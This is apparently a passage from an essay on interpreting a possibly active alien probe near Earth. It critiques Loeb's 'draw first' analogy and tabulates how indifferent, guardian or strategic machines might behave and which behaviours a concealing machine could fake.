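Loeb ends by comparing the encounter to a Wild West gunfight, in which the survivor may be the one who draws first. This fits badly with the rest of his advice, because whoever shoots first stops collecting evidence and might make an indifferent machine hostile. His later warning to the military about firing on unidentified objects is better advice.

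### What a working machine might do

If astronomers found an artificial object that was still active, they could compare its behaviour with what they would expect from each kind of motive. They should also allow for how it came to be here, since a probe found near Earth may be more likely than most probes to be looking for life.

A machine that wanted to stay hidden could make small course changes look like the push of escaping gas. But a push as gentle as the one on 3I/ATLAS would change an object's speed by only about 10 metres per second in a hundred days, so a sharp turn would reveal the machine.

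| Observation | If it is indifferent to us | If it is a guardian | If its interest is strategic | Could a machine that conceals itself fake this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It manoeuvres | It heads for energy or materials, wherever people happen to be | It moves to stop something that threatens people, such as an asteroid | It moves to get a better view of our technology, or out of range of our weapons | It could pass off small changes as escaping gas, but not large ones |
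| It aims transmissions | It sends them to its makers or to other machines | It might warn us of a danger, or report to other guardians | It might report home after a weapons test, or ask us questions | It could easily fake a friendly message, and could hide a narrow beam by pointing it away from Earth |
| It responds to human activity | It responds only when we get in its way | It responds when lives are at risk, even if it gains nothing | It responds to threats and to chances to learn | It could stage a rescue to win trust, though it would have less reason to if the rescue cost it a lot |
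| It stays near Earth for a long time | It likes the orbit | It is standing guard | It is watching us | It could pose as a wreck or an asteroid while it stayed |
| It doesn't respond to us | It has no reason to respond | It may have a rule against interfering | It may be hiding, or may not think we matter yet | Yes, very easily, and a broken machine would look the same |
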